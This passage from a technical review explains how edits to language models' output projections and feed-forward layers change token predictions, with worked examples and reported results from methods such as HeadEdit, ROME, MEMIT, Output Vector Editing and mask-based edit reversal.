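Δu_i = −log(r) Ω_i / A_i

Coordinates with larger slopes in the regression get larger shares, so most of the change falls on a small part of the vector.

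In the derivation, A is the negative of the average hidden state. Multiplying Δu by the average state then gives exactly log r, so the edit adds log r to the logit on average. The amount added varies between contexts only to the extent that the chosen coordinates do.

The tests covered ten randomly chosen tokens in each of three models, with requested factors of up to 20 in either direction. The error is the absolute difference between log r and the logarithm of the factor actually achieved:

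| Model | Text used for the fit | Other Wikipedia text | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| GPT-2, random direction | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.29 |
| GPT-2 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GPT-J | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

With no edit, the error is 1.10, which is the average size of the requests. An error of 0.19 means that the result is typically about 1.2 times larger or smaller than the requested factor, and an error of 0.64 means about 1.9 times. The method is accurate in GPT-2 and GPT-J but removes less than half of the error in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2, two passages were enough to find a usable direction.

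When every coordinate received an equal share, the error in GPT-2 was 2.79, much higher than with no edit. The formula divides by A_i, so equal shares produce huge changes in coordinates whose slopes are close to zero.

Cho and colleagues found small side effects. With the edited token left out, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions was less than one millionth in all three models. A low figure was likely anyway, though. GPT-J has untied embeddings, so the edit can't change any other logit. GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL have tied embeddings, so the edit also changes the token's input vector. But most tokens in a vocabulary of 50,257 are rare, and the ten randomly chosen ones probably seldom appeared in the test text.

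Cho and colleagues call their algorithm "elegant but not practical" because adjusting a token's score directly at the output is faster and more accurate. The algorithm was useful as an experiment because it showed that moving an output vector along the fitted direction changes the token's probability by a predictable amount.

### Changing all the output vectors together

Avoiding a tone or a habit usually involves many tokens. Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, therefore trained one matrix M that changes every output vector, replacing w_t with w_t + εM w_t, where ε sets the strength. The new logit is

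(w_t + εM w_t) · h = w_t · (h + εMᵀh)

The right-hand side shows that the same result comes from leaving W_U alone and changing the last hidden state.

They compared this method, LM-Steer, with a "soft blacklist", which learns one constant for each token and adds it to the token's logit in every context. Adding a fixed vector v to the last state has much the same effect, because it changes token t's logit by w_t · v whatever the prompt. The results below are for GPT-2 Large:

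| Measure | Soft blacklist | LM-Steer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of toxic text (lower is better) | 0.154 | 0.089 |
| Positive continuations of negative prompts | 25.6% | 41.2% |
| Perplexity when avoiding toxicity (lower is better) | 18.3 | 28.3 |
| Perplexity when aiming for positive text (lower is better) | 99.5 | 41.2 |

Constant edits reduced toxic text fairly well and kept the output more fluent than the context-dependent edit did, perhaps because avoiding certain words removes much of the toxicity. Turning a negative passage positive depends more on context, and the context-dependent edit did much better on that task.

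### HeadEdit

*HeadEdit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a method that makes a context-dependent change without training a matrix. The method starts with pairs of completions for the same prompt, one undesirable (such as refusing a harmless request) and one desirable. It runs the model on both and summarizes each completion's last-layer states in one vector, either by taking an early state or by averaging over several positions. It then subtracts the desirable vector from the undesirable one.

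These differences, with their mean removed, form the rows of a matrix. HeadEdit takes the matrix's top r singular directions, with r at most 8, as the columns of V. The product VVᵀh is the part of the last state that lies in this subspace, and the edit scales that part:

z′ = W_U(I − αVVᵀ)h

One can group the bracket with W_U to get an edited output projection or with h to get an edited hidden state, and the logits are the same either way. A value of α between 0 and 1 shrinks the component, α = 1 removes it, and larger values reverse it.

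In a two-dimensional example, let V be the single direction (1, 0), and let the output vectors be (1, 0) for a token that begins a refusal and (0, 2) for one that begins an answer. With α = 0.5:

| Prompt | State | Refuse, answer (before) | Refuse, answer (after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (3, 1) | 3, 2 | 1.5, 2 |
| Unsafe | (6, 1) | 6, 2 | 3, 2 |

The edit lowers the refusal logit by 1.5 for one prompt and by 3 for the other, because the two states have different components along V. The model now answers the harmless request but still refuses the unsafe one.

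In the experiments, HeadEdit changed only the prediction of the first generated token. The rest of the response differed because the model continued from a different first token. In one example, Gemma 3 had correctly named Afghanistan as the country bordering Iran, Pakistan and four other states. When the user expressed doubt, the unedited model changed its answer to Russia. With HeadEdit, its reply began "Afghanistan is correct."

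He and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. The model had to answer harmless requests while refusing unsafe ones, call a tool only when it needed one, and keep to a correct answer when the user challenged it without evidence. They compared HeadEdit with four steering methods that change states or attention heads inside the network. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the third column shows whichever of the four did best in that row:

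| Task and model | Unedited | Best other steering method | HeadEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 70.8 | 71.6 |
| Refusals, Gemma-3-4B | 65.7 | 70.6 | 70.3 |
| Refusals, Llama-3.2-3B | 85.1 | 85.9 | 86.9 |
| Tool use, Qwen3-4B | 57.0 | 58.2 | 66.1 |
| Tool use, Gemma-3-4B | 52.0 | 53.0 | 54.9 |
| Tool use, Llama-3.2-3B | 63.2 | 70.0 | 67.0 |
| Challenged facts, Qwen3-4B | 37.8 | 45.7 | 47.1 |
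| Challenged facts, Gemma-3-4B | 25.3 | 26.5 | 30.9 |
| Challenged facts, Llama-3.2-3B | 42.7 | 44.5 | 49.4 |

HeadEdit outperformed the unedited model in all nine rows and every other steering method in seven. Some of its leads are small, and the test of challenged facts uses only 200 questions, so the consistency across tasks is stronger evidence than the result in any single row.

The tool results also involve a trade-off. In Qwen3-4B, unnecessary tool calls fell from 97.8% to 52.9% of the cases where no tool was needed, but necessary calls also fell, from 99.7% to 80.9%. Each of the three models refused exactly the same share of unsafe requests as before.

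An output edit can only use information that the last state already contains. On the tool task, a probe trained on the full state predicted whether a tool was needed with an AUROC of 0.939. The eight coordinates Vᵀh gave 0.810, and eight random directions gave 0.711. Although the random directions were fairly informative, editing along them barely changed the model's behaviour, even when He and colleagues scaled the edit to move the logits by the same overall amount.

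Fine-tuning on the same pairs, unlike HeadEdit, can change what earlier layers compute. It outperformed HeadEdit on challenged facts in all three models, with Llama reaching 61.0% after fine-tuning and 49.4% with HeadEdit. HeadEdit did better on tool use in all three models.

### Editing a token or a shared feature

Changing one output vector affects one token. HeadEdit affects every token whose output vector has a component along V, including tokens that never appeared in the pairs. *Sparse Readout Prism* offers a more direct way to study what tokens share, because it breaks each output vector into features:

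w_t = μ + Σ a_ti d_i + r_t

Here μ is the average output vector, d_i is the direction of feature i, a_ti is the strength of feature i at token t, and r_t is the part of the output that the features don't reproduce. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few directions in a large set. For Qwen3.5-2B, the set has 65,536 directions, and each token uses at most 256 of them.

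Tokens with related meanings share features. In Mistral's Ministral-3-8B, the output vector of "Thursday" includes features for weekday names and for the number four. A token's output vector can also include features for different senses of the word. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", features for software defects account for much of "bug"'s lead over "insect" in Qwen3.5-2B.

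The work tests editing at the output and leaves interventions inside the network to future research. Lead author Matteo He and three colleagues chose features using five swear words, then tested other swear words, each paired with an alternative next token. The edit subtracts a scaled sum of the chosen feature directions from the last state. In all 23 cases where Qwen3.5-2B had ranked the swear word above the alternative, the edit reversed the order. Directly lowering the logits of the original five words did not reverse the order in any of these cases.

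The zero follows from the design, because lowering the five logits can't change the difference between the logits of two tokens outside the five. The 23 is the informative result. It shows that the five words share directions with other swear words and that an edit along these directions also affects those words.

A simpler way to find such a direction, without a sparse autoencoder, is to average the output vectors of the five words. The edit then subtracts this average. When both edits were scaled to change the full next-token distribution by similar amounts, the feature edit lowered the probability of choosing the swear word by 3.2 to 8.7 percentage points more than subtracting the average did in Qwen3.5-2B. But subtracting the average worked better at all four strengths in Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The evidence for editing shared directions is therefore stronger than the evidence for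 using these particular features.

Features also overlap, so removing one can partly remove another. Take the directions d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (0.6, 0.8), a token whose output vector is d_1 + d_2, and the state (2, 1). Each feature contributes 2 to the token's logit of 4. Removing the state's component along d_1 leaves (0, 1), which lowers the logit to 0.8, a drop of 3.2 instead of the predicted 2. In the trained models, measured drops closely tracked the predicted contributions. In the three Qwen3.5 models, the drops were 1.3 to 1.7 times as large as predicted, and overlap explained the excess in the two analysed further.

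It is also hard to go the other way and change just one token through the hidden state. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, looked for the vector that comes closest to changing one token's logit by a requested amount while leaving all others alone. Their method adds the vector to what a feed-forward neuron writes, but the calculation holds for any vector that goes directly to the output projection. The best vector in the least-squares sense achieves only a fraction

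c_t = w_tᵀ(W_UᵀW_U)⁻¹w_t

of the request. Over the whole vocabulary, these fractions add up to the number of dimensions d, provided that W_U has full rank. Their average is therefore d divided by the vocabulary size, which for GPT-2 is 768/50,257, or about 1.5%.

Requesting a larger change compensates for the shortfall but moves the other logits more. For a token with GPT-2's average fraction, if its logit changes by the full intended amount, the squared changes in all the other logits add up to at least 64 times the squared change in that token's logit. Spread over the other 50,256 tokens, this is a typical change of about 4% of the intended one, but the logits of tokens with similar output vectors can change much more.

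The edits differ in which tokens they affect and in whether the change depends on the context:

| Edit | Change in token t's logit | Tokens affected | Depends on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant added to one logit | c | One | No |
| New output vector for one token | Δu · h | One | Yes |
| Fixed vector v added to the last state | w_t · v | All with a component along v | No |
| HeadEdit | −α w_t · VVᵀh | All with a component in the subspace | Yes |

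If the goal is to stop a model from producing one particular string, such as a malformed token, editing a single output vector is more precise than editing a shared direction. Suppressing a category of words by editing individual vectors would require a complete list of those words. Editing a shared direction also affects unlisted words, but it is riskier because these can include harmless words with similar output vectors.

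### What tying changes

In a tied model, editing a token's output vector also changes its input embedding. Suppose someone moves the vector for "Paris" to make the model produce the word less often. In the prompt "Paris is the capital of", the residual stream at "Paris" now starts from a different vector, and the layers that retrieved "France" may no longer do so. The output formula doesn't cover this effect, so measuring it requires running the model.

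HeadEdit's three main test models are all tied, meaning they use the same table for input embeddings and output projection. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 as tied, like the smaller Qwen3 models. Storing W_U(I − αVVᵀ) in the shared table would also remove or reverse part of every input vector. HeadEdit avoids this by applying the change to the logits while the model runs, without altering the stored matrix. A permanent edit could avoid it by giving the model a separate copy of the table for output, but this would use the memory that tying saves.

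Some edits are meant to change how a model represents input tokens. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) presents EMBER, a method for erasing a concept from a model. It splits the embeddings of related tokens, such as "Harry", "Hogwarts" and "wand", into shared features and removes the concept's features from a small set of tokens. In a tied model, this would also change the same tokens' output scores.

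A tied vector doesn't serve its two purposes equally. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, found that in recurrent networks the shared table developed more like an untied model's output table than like its input table. In March 2026, Lopardo and colleagues reported the same for transformers. They compared tied models with similar untied ones, using either the cosine similarity of each token's vectors after the best linear mapping or the share of each token's ten nearest neighbours that two tables have in common:

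| Tied and untied model | Measure | Tied table and untied output | Tied table and untied input |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, two versions | Cosine similarity | 0.719 | 0.525 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B | Cosine similarity | 0.637 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | Shared neighbours | 71.0% | 36.6% |

The models in each pair also differ in other ways, such as training data or size, but the direction of the result is the same in every pair.

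Lopardo and colleagues attribute this to training. They trained a tied OLMo-1B, which uses the same table at the input and the output, and recorded the gradients (the corrections to the weights) from each use separately. Over the first 1,000 steps, the output side supplied about 70% of the total, measured by gradient size.

To test whether this imbalance causes the resemblance, they trained the model again with the input gradients multiplied by five. After 10,000 steps, they compared each tied table with the tables of an untied model at the same stage:

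| Training | Similarity to untied input | Similarity to untied output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.216 | 0.384 |
| Input gradients × 5 | 0.222 | 0.369 |

Both numbers moved in the predicted direction, but only slightly, and with one run per setting it is unclear how much they would vary by chance. If the gradients had otherwise stayed the same, multiplying the input side's gradients by five would have raised their share of the total from 30% to about 68%. But the table still resembled an output table far more than an input table, so the relative size of the gradients is probably not the only cause.

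The rebalanced model was no better overall. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 35.7 to 36.6, and its results on other benchmarks were mixed. Lopardo and colleagues also found that a tuned lens has more trouble translating the early states of tied models into the final prediction. At the input, the remaining error was about 9.2 bits for the tied OLMo-1B and 7.0 bits for the untied version. They acknowledge that later layers may make up for this. The similarity results suggest that directions found in a tied model's shared table mostly reflect how tokens compete at the output, and are a poorer guide to what the early layers read from them.

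## Why the two kinds of edit behave differently

An edit to the output projection changes how a model converts its final hidden state into token scores, while a feed-forward edit changes the hidden state itself, by an amount that depends on how well the input matches the edited key.

### One fact, two edits

Suppose "Paris" has the output vector (2, 0) and "Rome" has (0, 2). A prompt asking where the Eiffel Tower is ends in the state (1.5, 0.5), and a prompt asking for the capital of France ends in (1.5, 0.2), so the model answers "Paris" to both. The goal is to change the first answer to "Rome" and keep the second as "Paris". For now, the example ignores normalization and later layers and assumes untied embeddings.

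The output edit adds (2, 0) to the output vector of "Rome", which becomes (2, 2). The feed-forward edit is rank-one and adds (−1, 1) to the state when the layer's key is (1, 0), the key of the Eiffel Tower prompt. For any other key, it adds a multiple of this vector, as in ROME. If C is the identity matrix, the multiplier is the key's first coordinate.

| Prompt | Edit | Final state | Logit of Paris | Logit of Rome |
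|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | None | (1.5, 0.5) | 3 | 1 |
| | Output | (1.5, 0.5) | 3 | 4 |
| | Feed-forward | (0.5, 1.5) | 1 | 3 |
| Capital of France | None | (1.5, 0.2) | 3 | 0.4 |
| | Output | (1.5, 0.2) | 3 | 3.4 |
| | Feed-forward, if the key is (0, 1) | (1.5, 0.2) | 3 | 0.4 |
| | Feed-forward, if the key is (0.6, 0.8) | (0.9, 0.8) | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Both edits change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location to "Rome", but the output edit also changes its answer for the capital of France. It adds 2 × 1.5 = 3 to the logit of "Rome" on both prompts, because the two final states have the same first coordinate. An output edit will often affect other prompts with the same answer, since their final states must all give the highest logit with the same output vector. The two final states here have a cosine similarity of 0.98. The keys come from an earlier point in the computation,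 where the model represents the Eiffel Tower on one prompt and France on the other, so they can be perpendicular even when the final states are nearly the same.

If the key for France is (0.6, 0.8), the feed-forward edit also affects the prompt about France. That prompt receives 60% of the added vector, and the lead of "Paris" falls from 2.6 to 0.2. If the vocabulary contained only the two competing tokens, the probability of "Paris" would fall from 93% to 55%. A specificity test that only checks which answer is more probable would not detect this damage, although the answer would have changed if the prompt had received just over 65% of the vector.

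A different output edit could separate the two prompts by using the small difference between their final states. Adding (−1.33, 10) to the vector of "Rome" raises its logit by 3 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and leaves it unchanged on the other. But this vector is five times as long as (2, 0), and it makes the logit just as sensitive to small differences between other states. On a third prompt with the final state (1.5, 0.8), the edit would raise the logit by 6. Real models have thousands of coordinates, so a less extreme edit may exist, but it would still have to rely on differences that remain in the final state.

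In a larger vocabulary, the feed-forward edit would also change the logit of every other token whose output vector has a component along (−1, 1), while the output edit would still change only the logit of "Rome".

### What normalization and later layers add

RMSNorm divides all the logits for a prompt by the same positive number, r, so it changes the gaps between logits but not which token has the highest one. When the edit leaks to the capital-of-France prompt, r falls from 1.07 to 0.85, so the remaining lead is 0.23 instead of the 0.19 that the old r would give. RMSNorm also cancels any part of a write that points along the state, because this part only makes the state longer.

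Unlike an output edit, a feed-forward edit has to pass through normalization and all the later layers. If Δm is the change in what the edited layer writes, the change in the logits is approximately

Δz ≈ W_U J Δm

where J holds the derivatives of the final normalized state with respect to the state just after the edited layer. For a rank-one edit, Δm is a(k) · (v_* − Wk_*), the new value minus the old one, scaled by the key's share. The effect of the edit therefore depends on the prompt in two ways, through the share a(k) and through J. An output edit has neither factor and depends on the prompt only through the final normalized state.

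The worked example set J to the identity matrix. Suppose instead that later layers undo 70% of the edit, so that J multiplies (−1, 1) by 0.3. The final vector for the Eiffel Tower prompt is then (1.2, 0.8), and "Paris" scores 2.4 against 1.6 for "Rome", so the edit fails. Later layers could also amplify the edit or change its direction.

J includes a direct path only if the edited layer writes at the position where the model predicts the next token. ROME usually writes at an earlier position, the last token of the subject, so the vector has to pass through attention to reach the prediction position. The best vector to write may then be very different from the output vector of "Rome".

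The formula is reliable only for small changes, because J contains the slopes at the original state and a large write can move later layers to where the slopes differ. J also varies between prompts. The Jacobian lens uses an average of these derivatives, but the effect of an edit depends on the derivatives for the particular prompt.

Edits to the last feed-forward layer are a special case, since only normalization follows. In *Weight-Space Programming Changes How an LLM Uses Python for Computational Biology*, Sato (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 change the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B without gradient training. The first four edited models all had changes in the last block's feed-forward output matrix, and three of them had no other changes, with as few as 1,019 numbers altered in one case. Across 600 paired tests, the number of correct final answers rose from 64 to 100. In 36 of the 64 pairs where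 only the edited model was right, the original had already computed the correct value in Python but hadn't given it as a valid final answer. An edit this late can change what the model does with a result it already has, but it can affect the rest of the computation only through the tokens the model then generates.

### How much of an edit leaks in a real model

The leak of 0.6 in the worked example was arbitrary. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measured the same factor, a(k), in Llama-3.1-8B, using translations of the edited prompt. Leakage is desirable here, since a fact edited in English should also change in German. The factor peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12 for German but stayed below 0.08 in every layer for Hindi and Urdu, so prompts in those two languages received less than 8% of the change.

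The right share isn't enough if the prompt needs a different vector. Let r_1 be the vector that the English edit adds and r_2 the vector that an edit in the other language would have added. Verma and colleagues split r_2 into a part along r_1, equal to γ r_1, and a perpendicular part r_⊥. The squared gap between what the prompt needs and what it receives, relative to the squared length of r_1, is

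(γ − a)² + ‖r_⊥‖² / ‖r_1‖²

A better match between the keys can remove the first term but not the second, because a rank-one edit only adds multiples of r_1. Verma and colleagues found that the second term was the main obstacle. When they trained the model to represent translations more similarly, the keys matched much better but the edits carried over only somewhat better.

However, a large perpendicular part doesn't prove that the English vector would fail, because different vectors can lead the later layers to the same answer. After AlphaEdit changed CounterFact facts in English, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 97.0% of English prompts and 89.6% of German ones, even though German keys receive well under half of the change. The figures for Hindi, Urdu and Chinese were between 54% and 59%. These percentages are only a rough guide to transfer, because with ROME, German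 scored higher than English (72.6% against 50.8%), which transfer alone can't explain.

### Why a feed-forward write cannot move one logit alone

An edit to the output projection can raise the logit for "Rome" without changing any others. An edit to a feed-forward layer generally can't, because the layer writes a d-dimensional vector that determines the changes in all |V| vocabulary logits.

Suppose someone wants to change the logit of token s by δ and leave the others alone. In vocabulary space, the desired change is δe_s, where e_s is 1 at token s and 0 elsewhere. If the layer writes x, the direct change is W_U x. The closest match minimizes

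‖W_U x − δe_s‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives W_UᵀW_U x = δw_s, and so

x = δ (W_UᵀW_U)⁻¹ w_s

The logit of s then changes by w_s · x = c_s δ, where

c_s = w_sᵀ (W_UᵀW_U)⁻¹ w_s

This is the fraction that limited single-token changes through the hidden state. To see how large it can be, define

P = W_U (W_UᵀW_U)⁻¹ W_Uᵀ

The actual change in all the logits is δPe_s, and c_s is the diagonal element P_ss. P is symmetric and P² = P, so P_ss equals the sum of the squares of its own row:

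c_s = c_s² + Σ P_st², summed over all t ≠ s

So c_s lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 only if every other element in the row is zero, in which case no other logit changes. The diagonal elements add up to the trace of P. Moving the last factor of a product to the front doesn't change the trace, so the trace of P equals that of (W_UᵀW_U)⁻¹W_UᵀW_U, which is the d × d identity matrix. The fractions therefore add up to d and average d/|V|.

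In the worked example, two tokens share two dimensions and both fractions are 1. If "Milan" is added with the same output vector as "Rome", (0, 2), the fraction stays 1 for "Paris" but falls to 0.5 for "Rome" and "Milan". An attempt to raise "Rome" by 1 then raises "Rome" and "Milan" by 0.5 each, since any write changes them equally. In OLMo-7B, with 4,096 dimensions and 50,304 output vectors, the average fraction is about 0.08.

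### Output Vector Editing

Hakimi and colleagues derived this solution for Output Vector Editing, a method that stops a model from repeating passages of its training text. The method changes the vector that a neuron writes instead of switching the neuron off, which would remove everything it contributes. It looks for neurons that help produce a chosen token of the passage, then sets the target for each neuron's contribution to that token's logit at −20 times its original value.

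What the edit achieves depends on c_t, the fraction for the chosen token t. A neuron's original positive contribution is multiplied by

1 − 21c_t

With the average fraction in OLMo-7B, this is about −0.7, so the neuron now contributes negatively to the token. If c_t is below 1/21 (about 0.048), the neuron's contribution shrinks but stays positive.

The results match this prediction. Hakimi and colleagues collected 634 passages whose next 20 tokens OLMo-7B reproduced closely. They counted a passage as recoverable if any of 21 outputs, generated in different ways from the same beginning, still came close to the original. In a version of the method that edits at one position per passage, all 28 passages with a typical fraction below 0.05 remained recoverable, but only 43% of the 256 passages with a fraction of at least 0.20 did. The passages also differ in other respects, so the fraction may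 not account for the whole difference.

The main version of the method chooses the positions in the passage where a given change in the weights is predicted to produce the most suppression. The table compares it with REVS, an earlier method that also edits the vectors neurons write. REVS edits them until the token has dropped to a chosen range of ranks. The last row shows how often an edit spoiled correct predictions of the same tokens in other texts.

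| OLMo-7B | Output Vector Editing, up to 5 updates | Output Vector Editing, up to 20 updates | REVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average updates per passage | 5.0 | 19.4 | 376 |
| Passages still recoverable | 24.45% | 2.05% | 32.02% |
| Damage to the same tokens elsewhere | 19.31% | 53.34% | 4.06% |

With five updates, Output Vector Editing left fewer passages recoverable than REVS but did nearly five times as much damage to the same tokens in other texts. This damage to other texts makes it resemble an output edit. The neurons it changes are also active elsewhere, and 84% to 91% of the updates were in the last eight of the model's 32 layers, where few later layers can respond to the change. The effects on random text were small, so testing specificity only on random text would have missed most of the damage.

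The advantage over REVS also disappeared in the three other models. With five updates, 90% of passages remained recoverable in OLMo-1B, 73% in SmolLM-360M and 58% in Llama-2-7b, compared with 36%, 14% and 14% for REVS. In the two smallest models, d/|V| is about 0.04 and 0.02, below the threshold at which a contribution changes sign. This may partly explain why so many passages remained recoverable in those models, but it can't explain the result in Llama-2-7b, where d/|V| is about 0.13. However, REVS lowered Llama-2-7b's accuracy on a set of factual questions by almost nine points.

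The damage also builds up when edits remain in the model. After 50 passages, perplexity on Wikipedia text in OLMo-7B had risen by 1.3 from a starting value of 16.6. After 100, the rise averaged 53 and ranged from 1.5 to 108 depending on the order of the edits. The average rise with REVS was 2.1.

### An edit that depends on context

A feed-forward edit is most useful when a token must be handled differently in different contexts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make a small model turn every emoticon into a surprised face, such as ":o". A colon also appears in lists, times and program code, where the next token shouldn't be "o". A rule that maps the colon to "o", or a constant added to the logit of "o", would break these uses.

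The model had 67 million parameters and four layers. The researchers split its weight matrices into rank-one pieces, each with one vector that determines what activates it and another that it writes. In the third layer's feed-forward output matrix, they found six pieces that were active on the first character of an emoticon but nearly or entirely inactive elsewhere, including on the same character in other contexts. In one of these pieces, they replaced only the vector it writes. The new vector points along the output vector of "o", with the sign chosen so that the logit of "o" rises when the piece is active.

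The trigger supplies the context, and the output projection supplies the direction to write. The match isn't perfect, because the new vector can change what the one remaining layer computes. Writing along the output vector of "o" also raises the logits of tokens with similar output vectors, and the same similarity makes c_s small.

The comparison was with LoRA, a common training method that learns a low-rank addition to a matrix. The researchers applied it to the same matrix and trained it to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon while keeping other predictions unchanged. They measured side effects as the KL divergence from the original model, for a given probability of "o":

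| LoRA training examples | Up to 20 tokens before and after | All other text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | LoRA had smaller side effects | LoRA did not beat the manual edit |
| 947 | LoRA had smaller side effects | LoRA had smaller side effects |

With enough examples, training did better than the manual edit on both measures. The manual edit is more attractive when examples are scarce, and its changes are known exactly. The researchers describe the task as cherry-picked because the model happened to have pieces devoted almost entirely to emoticons. They didn't test an edit to the output vector of "o". The effect of that edit could also depend on context if the last state distinguishes an emoticon's colon from other colons. The experiment therefore rules out a fixed rule for each token, but not every possible output edit.

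### What remains of the old fact

An output edit in an untied model doesn't change any hidden state for a given text, so the old answer can be read from those states as easily as before. A feed-forward edit changes the states but doesn't necessarily remove the old answer from them. In the worked example, the edited Eiffel Tower state still has a component of 0.5 along "Paris", but its component along "Rome" is larger.

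How often the old answer remains in a model's intermediate states after an edit varies a great deal with the purpose of the edit and the dataset. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used ROME to replace known one-token answers in GPT-J with a meaningless word, then examined the intermediate states with the logit lens. For up to 38% of the facts, the old answer was among 20 candidate tokens from these states. When the edit inserted a false answer instead, as most fact edits do, the figure was above 99% on CounterFact but at most 45% on ZsRE.

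When Patil and colleagues changed the objective so that the edit also made the intermediate predictions as uncertain as possible, the share of facts whose old answer could still be read from the intermediate states fell from 38% to 2.4%. Yet for 28% of the facts, the old answer still appeared in a small set of replies to reworded questions, so removing an answer from the states on one prompt evidently doesn't always remove the fact.

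Edited models can also return to the old answer in their actual output. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. They tested edited prompts with text in front that referred to the old answer. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on facts from CounterFact, with ranges covering three kinds of added text:

| Method | Success on the edited prompt | Return to the old answer with added text |
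|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100% | 38–62% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 37–53% |
| AlphaEdit | 100% | 35–73% |

These percentages don't show how common the problem is, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or an older method had already returned to the old answer. But they didn't use AlphaEdit to select cases, so AlphaEdit's rates show that the problem isn't limited to the methods used for selection.

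Xie and colleagues also looked for the source of the old answer. At the last subject token, the old answer ranked below the new one throughout the earlier layers, even with the added text. Some attention heads in later layers then brought the old answer to the end of the prompt. When they switched these heads off in the ROME-edited model, the probability of the old answer fell from 57% to 36%, and the probability of the new answer rose from 16% to 21%.

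This pattern could arise because the heads retrieve a memory that the edit left intact, or because they copy the old answer from the added text, as induction heads do. Putting a third answer in the added text would help distinguish these explanations, because the model would have no stored association favoring that answer. The results show that added text can bring back the old answer despite the edit, but they are weaker evidence that the original memory survives.

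Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, avoided this problem by leaving the prompt unchanged. They looked for a single mask, a set of positions in an edited matrix where setting the weights to zero would reverse many different edits. For ROME, they trained the mask on 3,000 edits and then applied it to 1,700 edits of other facts. They counted an edit as reversed if the old answer became more probable than the new one.

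| Method | Model | Weights set to zero | Unseen edits reversed | Original top token restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Before masking, the old answer was more probable in at most 7.2% of cases. The percentage of weights refers to one matrix, although MEMIT edits several.

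The results on unseen edits are good evidence that the old facts survive. A fixed mask can't contain the old answer for each new subject, so the remaining weights must supply most of that information. The test facts came from the same ten relations as the training facts, so the mask could partly work by favouring common answers. But the model's original top token returned in 60% to 78% of cases, which would be hard to achieve by favouring common answers alone.

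To find out how an edit suppresses a fact that the model still stores, Holmov and colleagues measured what each layer contributed to the answer's logit. In GPT-2 XL, the edited feed-forward layer's contribution rose from 0.13 for original facts to 4.55 for edited ones, and later attention layers also contributed much more. In Llama-3.2-3B, the increase at the edited layer was modest, and most of the difference appeared in attention at layers 19 to 21. Later feed-forward layers behaved similarly for original and edited facts. The mask removed the extra attention contributions in both models.

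Holmov and colleagues conclude from this that edits work by drawing excessive attention to a strong new signal, which keeps the old fact from reaching the output. This fits the first-order formula, in which a write at the subject reaches the prediction only through attention. But a larger contribution from an attention layer doesn't by itself show that its heads attend more strongly, because a head with the same attention weights also passes on more if the vector it reads is larger.

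The shared mask may also have a simpler explanation. ROME adds a column times a row to the matrix, so its largest changes are where the column and row both have large entries. If these entries tend to be in the same places for different subjects, one mask can disable many edits by removing their largest changes. The old facts would still have survived, but the mask would work on many edits because of ROME's formula rather than a special mechanism in the model.

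In another experiment, the mask was active while ROME made new edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. Holmov and colleagues take this to mean that edits need the masked weights. The drop shows that ROME in its usual form depends on them, but ROME's formula assumes that every entry of the matrix is available, so a method designed to avoid the masked positions might succeed more often.

They also suggest that suppression explains why edits don't carry over to related facts. But when the related fact is about another subject, its different key may be enough to explain this, whether or not the old fact has survived.

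## Which directions at the output decide the prediction

The singular values of W_U rank the directions of the final hidden state by how much a step along each one changes the logits. But this ranking weights every token equally, while a prediction usually depends on only a few tokens.

### A direction for how common a token is

The direction that Cho and colleagues used to steer single tokens tracks how probable a token is on average. It follows largely from the softmax formula. For a context x with the final state h_x,

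log p_t(x) = w_t · h_x − log Z_x

where Z_x is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Averaging over many contexts gives

average of log p_t = w_t · h̄ − average of log Z

where h̄ is the average final state. The last term is the same for every token, so a token's average log-probability is exactly linear in its output vector.

Cho and colleagues' regression uses the logarithm of the average probability, α_t, instead. This logarithm is only approximately linear in the output vector, and is closest to linear for tokens whose probability varies little between contexts. If a token has a probability of 50% in half the contexts and 0.01% in the rest, its average probability is 25%, but its average log-probability corresponds to only 0.7%. The table shows how much this matters in practice. It gives the adjusted R² of each fit, which is the share of the variation in −log α_t that the regression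 explains, corrected for the number of coordinates.

| Model | Fit from output vectors | Fit from input vectors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.892 | Same table |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.893 | Same table |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.856 | 0.814 |
| GPT-J | 0.882 | 0.658 |

Fitting random numbers instead of probabilities gave a fit of at most 0.001. The good fit from output vectors is expected from the derivation. The fit from input vectors is more surprising, because untied models don't use these vectors in the softmax. Rare tokens' input vectors are updated less often during training, so the vectors may contain some information about token frequency.

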